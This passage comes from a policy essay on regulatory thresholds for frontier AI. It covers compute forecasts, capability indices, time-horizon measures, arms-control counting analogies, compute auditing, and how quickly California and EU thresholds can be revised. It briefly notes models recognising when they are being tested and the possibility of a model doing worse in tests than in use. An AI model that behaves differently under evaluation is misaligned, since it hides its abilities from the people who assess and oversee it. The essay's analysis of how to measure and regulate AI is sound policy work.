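A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that around 20 models were above the EU's 10^25 threshold at the end of 2024. In April 2026, Bertuzzi warned in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, a comment for the legal news service MLex, that tens of models would pass it in the coming months.

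The main forecast for the American threshold is Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025). It projects the compute of the largest training run from spending, chip prices and training time. It then assumes that smaller models will be distributed below that run in the proportions seen since 2010, and counts how many models exceed the threshold. In the main scenario, the largest run's compute grows 4.6-fold a year.

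| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | about 10 | 61 |
| Median: trends continue | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and more companies take part | about 80 | 528 |

If the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, a threshold set at the level of the largest run today would be only a tenth of the largest run 18 months later. Epoch AI expects regulators either to cope with a large number of models or to raise the threshold.

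The forecast covers only "notable" models, such as those that are widely used, highly cited or the best at some task. It also counts a training run once, however many versions a company makes from it. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model because R1 started from V3. A regulator that treated every version separately would have more work. The forecast misses more models further from the frontier. By May 2025, at least 324 models had probably used over 10^23 operations, but Epoch AI classed only 156 of them as notable.

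However, the count depends on outside estimates of training compute. If outsiders have overestimated Anthropic's runs, as McCandlish says, some models may be misclassified. The forecast also assumes that developers will keep spending their growing budgets on larger runs. If they spend more on experiments and reinforcement learning instead, fewer models will cross 10^26, even though the models won't be less capable.

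Covering too many models is an affordable mistake if crossing the threshold leads only to testing. At $350,000 per evaluation, testing all 235 models in the median scenario would cost about $82 million, while Epoch AI expects the hardware for the largest training run to cost $200 billion by 2030. The mistake would be more serious under a licensing law, because many of those developers would need permission to release models far behind the frontier.

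The two failures can happen together. Under a threshold of 10^26 operations, a weak model trained with 2×10^26 stays above the line however outdated it becomes, while a newer and better model trained with 7×10^25 stays below it. Raising the threshold would remove the old model without catching the new one, and lowering it to 5×10^25 would catch the new model along with every weak one between 5×10^25 and 10^26. Compute still works as a filter if regulators are willing to set the threshold low and test many models, but on present evidence 10^26 is too high for that.

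### Have developers moved because of the law?

Legal scholars foresaw deliberate migration below compute thresholds before there was much law to avoid. Sandra Wachter, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, warned in 2024 that a compute threshold gives developers a reason to keep models under it without making them less dangerous. So far, the evidence points more towards drift than deliberate migration.

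McCandlish and Kaplan attribute Anthropic's smaller training runs to better algorithms. A company could claim this to hide an attempt to avoid the law, but Anthropic is also asking for a lower threshold that would cover more of its models. Smaller models are also usually cheaper to run, so developers have good reasons to want them regardless of the law.

The timing fits this explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* finds a roughly twofold acceleration in OpenAI's capability scores in 2024 and a similar one in Anthropic's in late 2025, and suggests that reinforcement learning caused both. If a new law had caused them, they would probably have happened at about the same time. The gap looks more like one company adopting a technique after the other, although it doesn't rule out a smaller legal effect.

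A stricter rule could change this. Kaplan expects that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be less safe. Larger models did better in Anthropic's automated tests for misbehaviour, where a lower score is better. Haiku, the smallest Claude 5.5 model, scored 3.19, and Opus, the largest, scored 2.79. Fable 5.2, which is larger still, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

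Researchers could look for migration using a method that economists use to study tax thresholds. They would estimate how many models should fall just below 10^26 if the law had no effect, then check whether the actual number was higher. Epoch AI's historical distribution of training compute could provide that estimate. Researchers could repeat the comparison for the years before the state laws and at figures with no legal significance, such as 5×10^25.

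There may be too few models for a clear answer. If researchers expected three models between 8×10^25 and 10^26 and found six, chance alone would produce six or more about 8 per cent of the time. Errors in the estimates are a bigger problem. Nesov's fourfold revision would move a model across that range and well beyond it, so researchers would need compute totals from the developers. The method would also miss a company that avoided the law by distilling a model with 10^24 operations, because that model would be far below the threshold.

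Records from before a training run would be more useful. If a company planned a run of 1.3×10^26 operations, received legal advice and then cut it to 9.5×10^25 without changing its budget or method, the law would be the likely reason for the cut. If an experiment had just shown that a smaller run would give the same result, technical progress would be the better explanation. Investigators should also check whether the company shifted computation to work that isn't counted, for example by generating more synthetic data as it shortened the training run.

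Some of this information may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessors have. Yearly totals could show that reinforcement learning is using a growing share of compute, but evaluators would also need the original training plans and the reasons for changing them.

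## Can a software capability be counted?

If compute no longer tracks capability closely, lawmakers could try to count capability itself. They would need a unit, a way to observe how much each party has, and an agreed rule for converting what they observe into a legal figure. The naval powers had all three for warships, although several governments lied about their ships' weight. For AI models, each of the three is hard to establish.

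### A ship and a model

The naval unit was the ton of standard displacement. Tons can be added together, so two 5,000-ton cruisers used the same share of a navy's total as one 10,000-ton cruiser. It was also obvious what counted as one ship. Nobody could copy a hull overnight, and converting one took months in a dockyard.

A trained model is a file of numbers that its owner can copy within hours. A thousand copies can do far more work than one, but each would get the same score on a test. Two models that each score 80 are also not equivalent to one that scores 160, so a treaty could not give a country a total capability to divide among its models the way Britain divided its cruiser tonnage among its ships.

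It is often unclear what counts as one model. Epoch AI's forecast for compute thresholds counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, but Epoch AI lists them separately in its capability data, with V3 at 133.1 points and R1 at 139.7. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and only approved organisations can use Mythos. They would be one model under a law that counts sets of weights and two under a law that counts products. If the law tested for help with cyberattacks, Mythos might be above its threshold and Fable below it.

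A model's abilities are also harder to observe than a navy's weapons. A naval attaché could count ships and guns from the dock, but even the company that trained a model can't determine its abilities by inspecting its weights. A tester has to run the model on tasks, and the results depend on the tools, prompts and amount of inference compute the tester allows.

The naval powers agreed on their rule by bargaining, and fixed categories and totals without ever finding a "yardstick" for comparing cruisers. Governments would also lack a yardstick if they had to decide how much skill at biology equals a given level of skill at breaking into computers.

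### Putting many tests on one scale

The simplest measure of capability is a benchmark score, but Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. By then the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer distinguish them. If a law based its threshold on one benchmark, every serious model would soon pass it.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by joining many benchmarks together. Its method comes from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation:

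expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how fast the expected score rises around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks in the index, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As a model improves from 140 to 150 points, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI.

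The software estimates the tests' difficulties together with the models' capabilities, using models that took more than one test. Suppose an easy test and a hard one both have a slope of 0.2, and one model scores 88 per cent on the easy test and 50 per cent on the hard one. According to the equation, the model's capability is 10 points above the easy test's difficulty and equal to the hard test's, so the hard test must be 10 points more difficult. Now suppose an old model took only the easy test and scored 50 per cent, while a newer one took only the hard test and scored 27 per cent. The old model is level with the easy test and the newer one is 5 points below the hard test, so the newer model is 5 points above the old one, although they never took the same test.

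The resulting scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and reports a range for each model that should contain its true value with 90 per cent probability.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | None (fixed by definition) |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | 156.4 to 161.5 |
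| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |

These figures are from Epoch AI, whose data also show the best reasoning models gaining about 14 points a year since September 2024. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top score of 169. GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 had 166.

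The ranges are wide enough to matter in court. If a law had set its threshold at 160 points last summer, four models released by early August, including Fable 5 and Opus 5, would have been above it on the best estimate, but none of their ranges lay entirely above 160. Three others, including GPT-5.5, had best estimates below 160 but ranges that extended above it. Fable 5's range is 6.4 points wide, which is more than five months of progress at the recent pace. Some of this uncertainty concerns a model's distance from the two anchor models, so Epoch AI can often rank two recent models more confidently than it can place either on the scale.

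### Why an index value makes an awkward legal number

An index point depends on the data and the statistical method behind it, whereas a ton meant the same thing in 1936 as in 1922. Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks at once, so a model's score can shift when somebody tests a different model. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 points, three fewer than in the October newsletter. A threshold of 168 would have covered the model at 169 points but not at 166, even though the model itself had not changed.

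Epoch AI has also moved the index to a Bayesian model, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents as giving better-justified ranges. In November, Tim H objected to one of its settings in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026). The equation has no finite capability for a perfect score, so Epoch AI treats anything above 99.9 per cent as 99.9. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9 per cent puts an AI model about 33 points above the test's difficulty, but a score of 99 per cent puts it only 22 above. Other benchmarks dilute the effect in the final index, but a developer's lawyer could reasonably ask why the regulator chose one cut-off and not the other.

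Errors in the tests lead to further adjustments. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43 per cent for the first version of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Epoch AI rescales scores on such tests so that the highest achievable score becomes 100 per cent. The highest achievable score on this version is 57 per cent, so a raw score of 40 per cent becomes about 70 per cent.

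Drafters could avoid these shifts by freezing the index to a named dataset, program and date. But a frozen index could not add new tests and would saturate as single benchmarks do. Drafters would also have to specify whose version they meant. Anthropic built its own from Epoch AI's code and added many internal benchmarks, and the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. Epoch AI's version scores o3 at 147.1, while Anthropic's scores it at 149.

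A single number also hides how uneven models are. On Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trails it by three in software engineering, and Astra's scores range from 164 in software to 170 in mathematics. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds the same problem to be more pronounced when it adds people to the scale. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single ranking can fit both results, so the post uses four axes instead of one.

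Highly specialised models can get a low ECI score despite being very capable in their own field. A general index would therefore miss small models specialised in hacking, which compute thresholds already miss. Epoch AI has a separate index for cybersecurity, on which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both score 171 and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scores 160. That index is closer to what a law on cyberattacks needs, but Mantell and Stewart warn that some of its scores rest on only a few tests.

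People have started to write index values into proposals anyway. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), posted on LessWrong in November, asks companies to devote a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach that score. At 14 points a year, the best models would get from 169 to 205 in about two and a half years. The 205 figure seems to come from comparing the worst nuclear disaster, which cost $700 billion, with a recent hack that cost $3 billion to $6 billion. The disaster cost roughly 150 times as much, which is a little over seven doublings. ptd assumes that danger doubles every 5 points, so that would put the threshold about 36 points above 169.

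Little evidence supports the assumption, as ptd acknowledges. Epoch AI had observed that, when the index was new, a 5-point increase roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon, a measure of how long a task a model can complete. That observation doesn't concern harm. Doubling a ship's weight doesn't double its danger either, but the naval negotiators never had to assume that it did.

### Measuring ability in human working time

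METR developed the time horizon, which has a more intuitive unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. Its testers time people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to a model. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, they fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent. It does not measure how long the model works, which may be only a few minutes.

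With human time on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(β(log₂ t − log₂ h)))

where t is the human time, h is the 50 per cent horizon and β is the steepness. The choice of success rate makes an enormous difference. If β is 0.7 and the 50 per cent horizon is 8 hours, the 80 per cent horizon is about 2 hours and the 99 per cent horizon is about 5 minutes. A statute that gave a number of hours without a success rate would mean almost nothing.

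*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original study, describes how METR measured the human times. People had up to eight hours and were paid extra for speed or success. METR left out those who gave up or got the answer wrong and took the geometric mean of the remaining times, so times of one, two and four hours would give two hours. If half the people who try a task fail, the recorded time comes only from the better half, and the task looks easier than it is for a typical professional.

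In the early results, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for o3, doubling about every seven months. The estimates became less certain as they grew. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the central estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes and the 95 per cent range was 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

The top of that range is so high because the test had too few long tasks to rule it out. METR replaced the task set in January 2026, but its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) noted that the newest models already failed relatively few of the new tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that by March there were about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks alone often left an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. METR now labels any measurement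 above 16 hours unreliable.

The time horizon therefore can't be measured reliably in the range that a law on frontier AI would need to cover. If legislators had set the threshold at 40 hours, a working week, no tester could say with confidence which models had crossed it. Even at 8 hours, where the tasks are better, an error of a factor of two in either direction gives a range of 4 to 16 hours. This range spans two doublings, or 14 months of progress at the original pace. Longer tasks would help, but each one requires paying several experts for days or weeks of work, and models may have improved by the time the results are in.

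### What a score leaves out

A model that scores well on single tries can still be inconsistent. A model with a 97 per cent chance of success on each independent try would succeed five times in a row only 86 per cent of the time.

The figure a regulator should use depends on the danger, so a single legal definition of "capable" could not serve every purpose. An attacker who can try a hundred times needs only one success, so the law should count the best result in many attempts. For an AI agent that runs a power station, which has to be right every time, it should count the consistent score.

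A model's test results also depend on elicitation, the way testers draw out its capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has studied more than 30 frontier systems. It concludes, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, that scaffolding remains a key factor in pushing the frontier forward. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through a task in steps. Two testers using the same weights but different scaffolding can get different results without either making a mistake.

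Extra inference compute measurably affects a model's score. OpenAI's Pro versions use more of it for each answer. In Epoch AI's data, the score gap between the ordinary and Pro versions was 0.3 points for GPT-5, 1.8 for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. The ranges overlap, so the upward trend may be chance, but a threshold of 160 would have separated the two versions of GPT-5.5. Customers can often choose how much compute a model uses. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 65 on the firm's own index at the second-highest effort setting, which costs $2.72 per task. The highest setting costs $1.04 more per task.

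Testers don't always record such choices. Epoch AI ran one model 16 times on a test and got a mean score of 55 per cent, give or take 3 points, which differed from a score others had published. It blamed differences in the settings but could not trace the cause, because testers often don't report the prompt or the temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

A model's safeguards can also distort a test of its ability. Claude Fable 5's safety filters flagged some harmless benchmark questions. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers could either count a refusal as a failure or let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead. In Artificial Analysis's index, the older model answered about 8 per cent of the tasks, so the published score reflects the performance of both models. That score may be what a customer needs, but someone who stole the weights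 would not have to keep the filters. Independent testers had no access to Mythos 5, the version without the filters.

Some models also recognise when they are being tested, as Kaplan noted of Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's automated tests for misbehaviour. This weakens the assumption that a model acts in a test as it would elsewhere, though it doesn't mean that the model scores lower on tests of ability. A capability trigger would miss a model that did less well in tests than in use.

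High scores can also mislead, because developers can train towards particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. To test whether good scores carry over to ordinary work, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on the index. Only one employer graded the work, and the set of tasks was small (an earlier round had 11), so the exact gap may not mean much. Still, a regulator who relied on the index would have treated the two models as roughly equal.

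Most of these problems make a model look less capable than it is, and only a few make it look more capable. A good result is strong evidence that a model can do at least that much, provided nobody trained it on the answers, but a poor result is weak evidence of a limit because a better tester might have got a better one. A law can therefore use a test more confidently to bring a model under its rules than to exempt it.

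### Counting missiles when the danger is warheads

Cold War negotiators had a similar problem. They wanted to limit nuclear warheads, but warheads are small, and several can be hidden in the nose of one missile. Missile silos, submarines and bombers are large enough for satellites to photograph. In the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of July 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to count each missile and heavy bomber as carrying a set number of warheads for its type, whatever it actually carried. Each side could have up to 6,000 warheads by this count, on up to 1,600 missiles and bombers.

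| Carrier | Warheads attributed | What it could carry |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet SS-18 missile | 10 | Up to the attributed number |
| American Minuteman III missile | 3 | Up to the attributed number |
| American Trident II missile | 8 | Up to the attributed number |
| American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles | 10, for the first 150 bombers | Up to 20 cruise missiles |
| Soviet bomber with the same kind of missile | 8, for the first 180 bombers | Up to 16 cruise missiles |
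| Heavy bomber with other nuclear weapons only | 1 | 16 bombs, in the case of the American B-2 |

A submarine with 24 Trident II missiles counted as 192 warheads even if the navy had loaded only half that many. A side got no credit for loading fewer unless it formally lowered the number counted for that type of missile, which the treaty allowed within limits. Loading more was a violation, and inspectors could check for this by choosing a missile and counting the warheads it carried, without having to find every warhead in the country.

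The treaty counted a new type of missile as carrying the largest number of warheads it had carried in a flight test, with a minimum based on how much the missile could lift. Tests were hard to hide, and the treaty required both sides to share the data that missiles broadcast in flight. A military would also hesitate to rely on a load it had never tested.

The counting rule deliberately understated how many weapons bombers could carry. A fleet of 150 American bombers could carry 3,000 cruise missiles but count as only 1,500 warheads. Bombers are poor weapons for a surprise attack because they take hours to reach their targets, so the negotiators gave both sides a reason to prefer them to ballistic missiles. An inaccurate counting rule can still be useful, provided both sides know how it is inaccurate and accept it.

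New START, the 2010 successor treaty, counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile, though it still counted each bomber as one warhead. This was more accurate but depended more on access, with up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Without inspectors, each side could still count silos by satellite but not the warheads inside them.

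Drafters of AI thresholds could borrow the flight-test rule and assign each set of weights the best result that any approved tester has got from any version of it, with any tools and at any effort setting. Fable and Mythos would then share one figure, as would the two versions of GPT-5.5 if they share weights. A developer could not lower the figure with filters or a weak test, because the best result would still count.

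An important difference is that a missile's size limits how many warheads it can lift, so the attributed number was close to a maximum. A model's best result is only a minimum, because somebody may find better scaffolding next month or fine-tune the weights in an afternoon. The rule also needs a way to recognise which models belong to the same type. Missiles of one type came from known factories, but the developer of a fine-tuned model may not admit where its weights came from.

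### Verifying chips, data centres and training runs

Computing hardware is more like the missile silo than software is. AI chips are physical objects made by a few companies, and large data centres are visible from space and use a lot of electricity. A 2023-type chip uses around 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so a site that draws 140 megawatts probably has about 100,000 of them.

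A START-style rule could attribute to that site all the training its chips could do. At 4×10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 100,000 chips can perform 1.3×10^27 operations in a year, enough for twelve training runs of 10^26. If the owner used most of that capacity to serve customers, as it might, the rule would overstate the site's training severalfold. That would be tolerable for a rule used to decide where to send inspectors, but a cap on training that counted this way would also limit ordinary commercial use.

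Inspectors need further evidence to learn what the chips did. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights it is processing. The developer would keep a record of the training run, including its data and settings. An inspector could match fingerprints from a sample of chips to the declared runs, and repeat short stretches of the training to check that the record was true.

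Sampling makes this cheaper than it sounds. Suppose a company has a million chips and secretly puts 10,000 of them on an undeclared run. Each randomly chosen chip has a 1 per cent chance of belonging to it, and the chance that a sample of n chips includes at least one is

1 − 0.99^n

which reaches 95 per cent at about 300 chips. A smaller run is harder to find. A month-long run of 10^24 operations needs only about 1,000 chips, or 0.1 per cent of the fleet, and the inspector would have to sample about 3,000. The calculation also assumes that the fingerprints are genuine and that the inspector's list includes every chip. A hidden data centre defeats it completely.

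More recent proposals would audit a whole company. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. Lifland argues that nearly any limit on the inputs to AI research depends on such audits, including limits that never mention compute. For example, a company required to wait before using a new model internally could break that rule by running the model on unmonitored chips. He has "medium" confidence in these arguments.

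Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company could account for its compute. Every job would go into a database with the chip-hours it used and details such as the user, chip type, model and data. The company would add up the hours in each category and publish the totals. In their example, a company that devotes 66 per cent of its compute to making models more capable would cut that to 20 per cent.

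The choice of unit is a problem here too, because companies use several kinds of chip. At the speed assumed above, 10^26 operations take 69 million chip-hours, but a chip three times as fast needs only 23 million. Dean and Larsen devote an appendix to combining the different types. They also have to separate research that makes models more capable from other research, which can't be done with a meter.

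They say the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because the limit would put pressure on companies to evade it. With additional measures, they think they could hold the error to about 6 per cent, even under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, it would be acceptable under a 20 per cent limit, but it would exceed the whole 5 per cent allowance for private research in the AI Futures Project's stricter plan.

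| What outsiders check | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and inventories | Roughly how much computing a company could do | What the chips are doing, or whether it has others through undisclosed channels |
| Data centres, by satellite and power use | Where the large sites are and about how big | Whether a site is training models or serving customers |
| Records and fingerprints of training runs | That a declared run used the stated data, method and compute | That no run took place on unlisted chips |
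| Audited logs of all workloads | How a company divided its compute | How much better its models became as a result |
| Tests of the finished model | That the model can do at least what it did in the test | That it can do no more |

American governments have so far built little of the system needed for this kind of verification. California's SB 53 relies on developers to disclose their own evidence, which public bodies then check. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) supports this approach but finds that the state needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. Auditing compute would be a larger job, but auditors would at least know what they were counting.

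All the hardware checks are also better at finding large training runs than small ones. As better methods reduce the compute needed for a dangerous capability, the training runs that produce it take up less of a company's workload and eventually fit on hardware considered too minor to register. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on rented chips, and inspecting the original data centre will not show how many people have done so.

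## Can a threshold be revised fast enough?

Somebody has to keep a law's figures up to date, whether it counts operations, index points or chips. Lawmakers can take advice and then vote on a new figure, let an agency change it, write a formula into the law, or make the figure expire unless they renew it. These methods differ in speed and in who can obstruct them.

### How far a figure drifts in two years

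If training methods improve by a factor of r each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 / r² in two years. The estimates of r run from 1.9 to 4, so the ability would then take between 2.8×10^25 and 6.3×10^24 operations. At a threefold yearly gain it would take 1.1×10^25, and a threshold that was exactly right at the start would be nine times too high after two years. Over the same period, the largest training run would grow 21-fold at Epoch AI's rate of 4.6-fold a year.

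A two-year cycle is worse than this sounds, because the evidence behind a new figure is already old when the figure takes effect. Let d be the delay in years between the evidence and the new figure, and i the interval between revisions. Just before the next revision, the figure is too high by a factor of

r^(d + i)

If the yearly gain is threefold, a two-year interval between revisions plus a one-year delay allows a 27-fold drift. Shortening either the interval or the delay by a year reduces the drift to ninefold.

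### Advice to the legislature

SB 53 leaves the decision with California's Legislature. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The California Department of Technology lists what it has to take into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules on catastrophic risk
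- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether a developer can tell, before training or deploying a model, that the law will cover it
- how simple the test is
- whether outsiders can verify the result

None of the five mentions how dangerous models outside the definition might be. The first comes with an instruction to align with any federal definition, as far as that fits the Act's purposes. If Congress passed the July text of the FRONTIER Act, California's advisers would have to start from a figure that federal officials could raise but not lower.

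The department accepted input until 1 June 2026. McCandlish's disclosure that most of the year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations came six months later. The department could still use it, since the law requires it to assess recent evidence, but its report was due four weeks later. The Legislature would then need to pass a bill during 2027, and an ordinary California statute passed that year takes effect on 1 January 2028. That is 19 months after the deadline for input, and at the threefold rate, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 5.7 in that time. An urgency statute takes effect at once, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

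The Legislature can also do nothing. The department could recommend the same change every January without anyone having to vote on it.

An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. Lawmakers removed this power "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which lists the change alongside a higher revenue threshold and the removal of independent audits. The Attorney General's remaining task in the same part of the code, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, is to report each year on what whistleblowers have disclosed.

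### Change by an agency

SB 1047 would have gone further by letting a state agency update the definition of a covered model. In 2024 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed giving a new state body this power from 2027, and the final bill gave the job to the Government Operations Agency. If the agency did not act, the old figures would have stayed in force.

The agency had less power than it appeared to, because it could change the number of operations but not the cost conditions, which were set in the statute and moved only with inflation. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a training run had to reach about 1.4×10^26 operations before it cost $100 million. The agency could therefore have narrowed the law by raising the compute figure well above that level, but lowering it to 10^25 would not have covered any more models trained from scratch. Drafters who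 give an agency one number to adjust should check whether another condition makes the adjustment useless. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would let a commission adjust the initiative's 10^26 figure by regulation.

#### The EU's unused power

The European Commission can already revise the AI Act's thresholds. Under Article 51(3), reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, it "shall" amend them when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware, so the Commission can move the figure in either direction. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reads the article as a statutory duty, but the Commission decides when a change is necessary and has no deadline.

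The Commission would make the change through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers the legislators have given it. Article 97 of the EU AI Act sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts from each member state, adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit. Either body can block the act within three months, and either can extend that period by three months. If both agree, they can let it through early.

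The Parliament and the Council can object to a delegated act but cannot rewrite it. An objection needs a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, so two governments, even France and Germany, could not stop a change on their own. Governments have more influence before the Commission adopts the change.

France and Germany have used that influence to push for a higher threshold, which would ease the burden on local firms. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission planned to brief member states about an update on 18 September 2025. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, supported a revision combined with a way for developers to rebut the classification.

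In February 2026 the review was still among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an account of an internal note. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended dozens of the Act's articles. It restated the Commission's power under Article 51(3) but did not change the figure.

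*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the EU's AI Office presented a review of recent capabilities, incidents and automated AI research to the AI Act's advisory forum. By early December the threshold was still 10^25, and no act changing it was publicly known. An act adopted that month would normally take effect between March and June 2027.

The July regulation went from proposal to law in about eight months. The Commission had preferred to keep the threshold out of those wider reforms because it could change the figure on its own. More than fourteen months after the planned briefing, the supposedly quicker procedure has produced nothing.

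The delay may have less to do with the procedure than with disagreement over whether to raise or lower the threshold. The largest training runs now far exceed 10^25, which is a reason to raise it. But raising it to 10^26 could remove the presumption of systemic risk from most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Article 51(3) doesn't settle the question, because "the state of the art" could refer to the size of the largest runs or to how little compute a strong model now needs.

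#### Staff and lobbying

The Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Changing a threshold takes few people, but lowering it adds more developers to supervise. An understaffed agency therefore has a reason to leave a threshold alone or raise it.

The AI Office knows more than a legislature would. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the office has received information from developers and held technical discussions with them since August 2025. However, the threshold would cover the companies best placed to advise the office on where to set it.

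American export controls on computers offer a longer record of agency revision. In 1996 an exporter needed a licence to sell a civilian buyer in China or Russia a computer capable of more than 7 billion theoretical operations a second. By 2002 officials had raised the figure to 190 billion, a 27-fold increase. Congress slowed them in 1997 by imposing a 180-day wait before each increase, then cut the wait to 60 days in 2000 because computers were improving too quickly.

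Officials revised that figure often, but computer makers lobbied hard for each increase. A lower AI threshold has fewer natural supporters in industry, although Anthropic has asked for one. Officials with the power to raise or lower a threshold may therefore only raise it in practice.

Congress could not copy the EU's procedure exactly. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983, in *INS v. Chadha*, that one house cannot cancel an executive decision by itself. To overturn an agency's new threshold, both houses would have to pass a resolution and send it to the president, so a revision would be harder to block than in Europe.

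### A formula

A formula can update a threshold each year without a new decision. California's SB 1047 would have raised its dollar amounts annually with inflation, starting in 2026. This works because government statisticians publish an inflation rate on a fixed schedule, but no government publishes a rate of improvement in AI training methods.

Legislators could still choose a rate and write it into the law. Suppose a statute divides its compute threshold by three every year, so that 10^26 becomes 3.3×10^25 after one year and 1.1×10^25 after two. If methods improve only 1.9-fold a year, the threshold will be about ten times too low after five years. If they improve fourfold, it will be about four times too high. Those errors are large, but smaller than the error from leaving the threshold at 10^26, which would be between 25 and 1,000 times too high by then.

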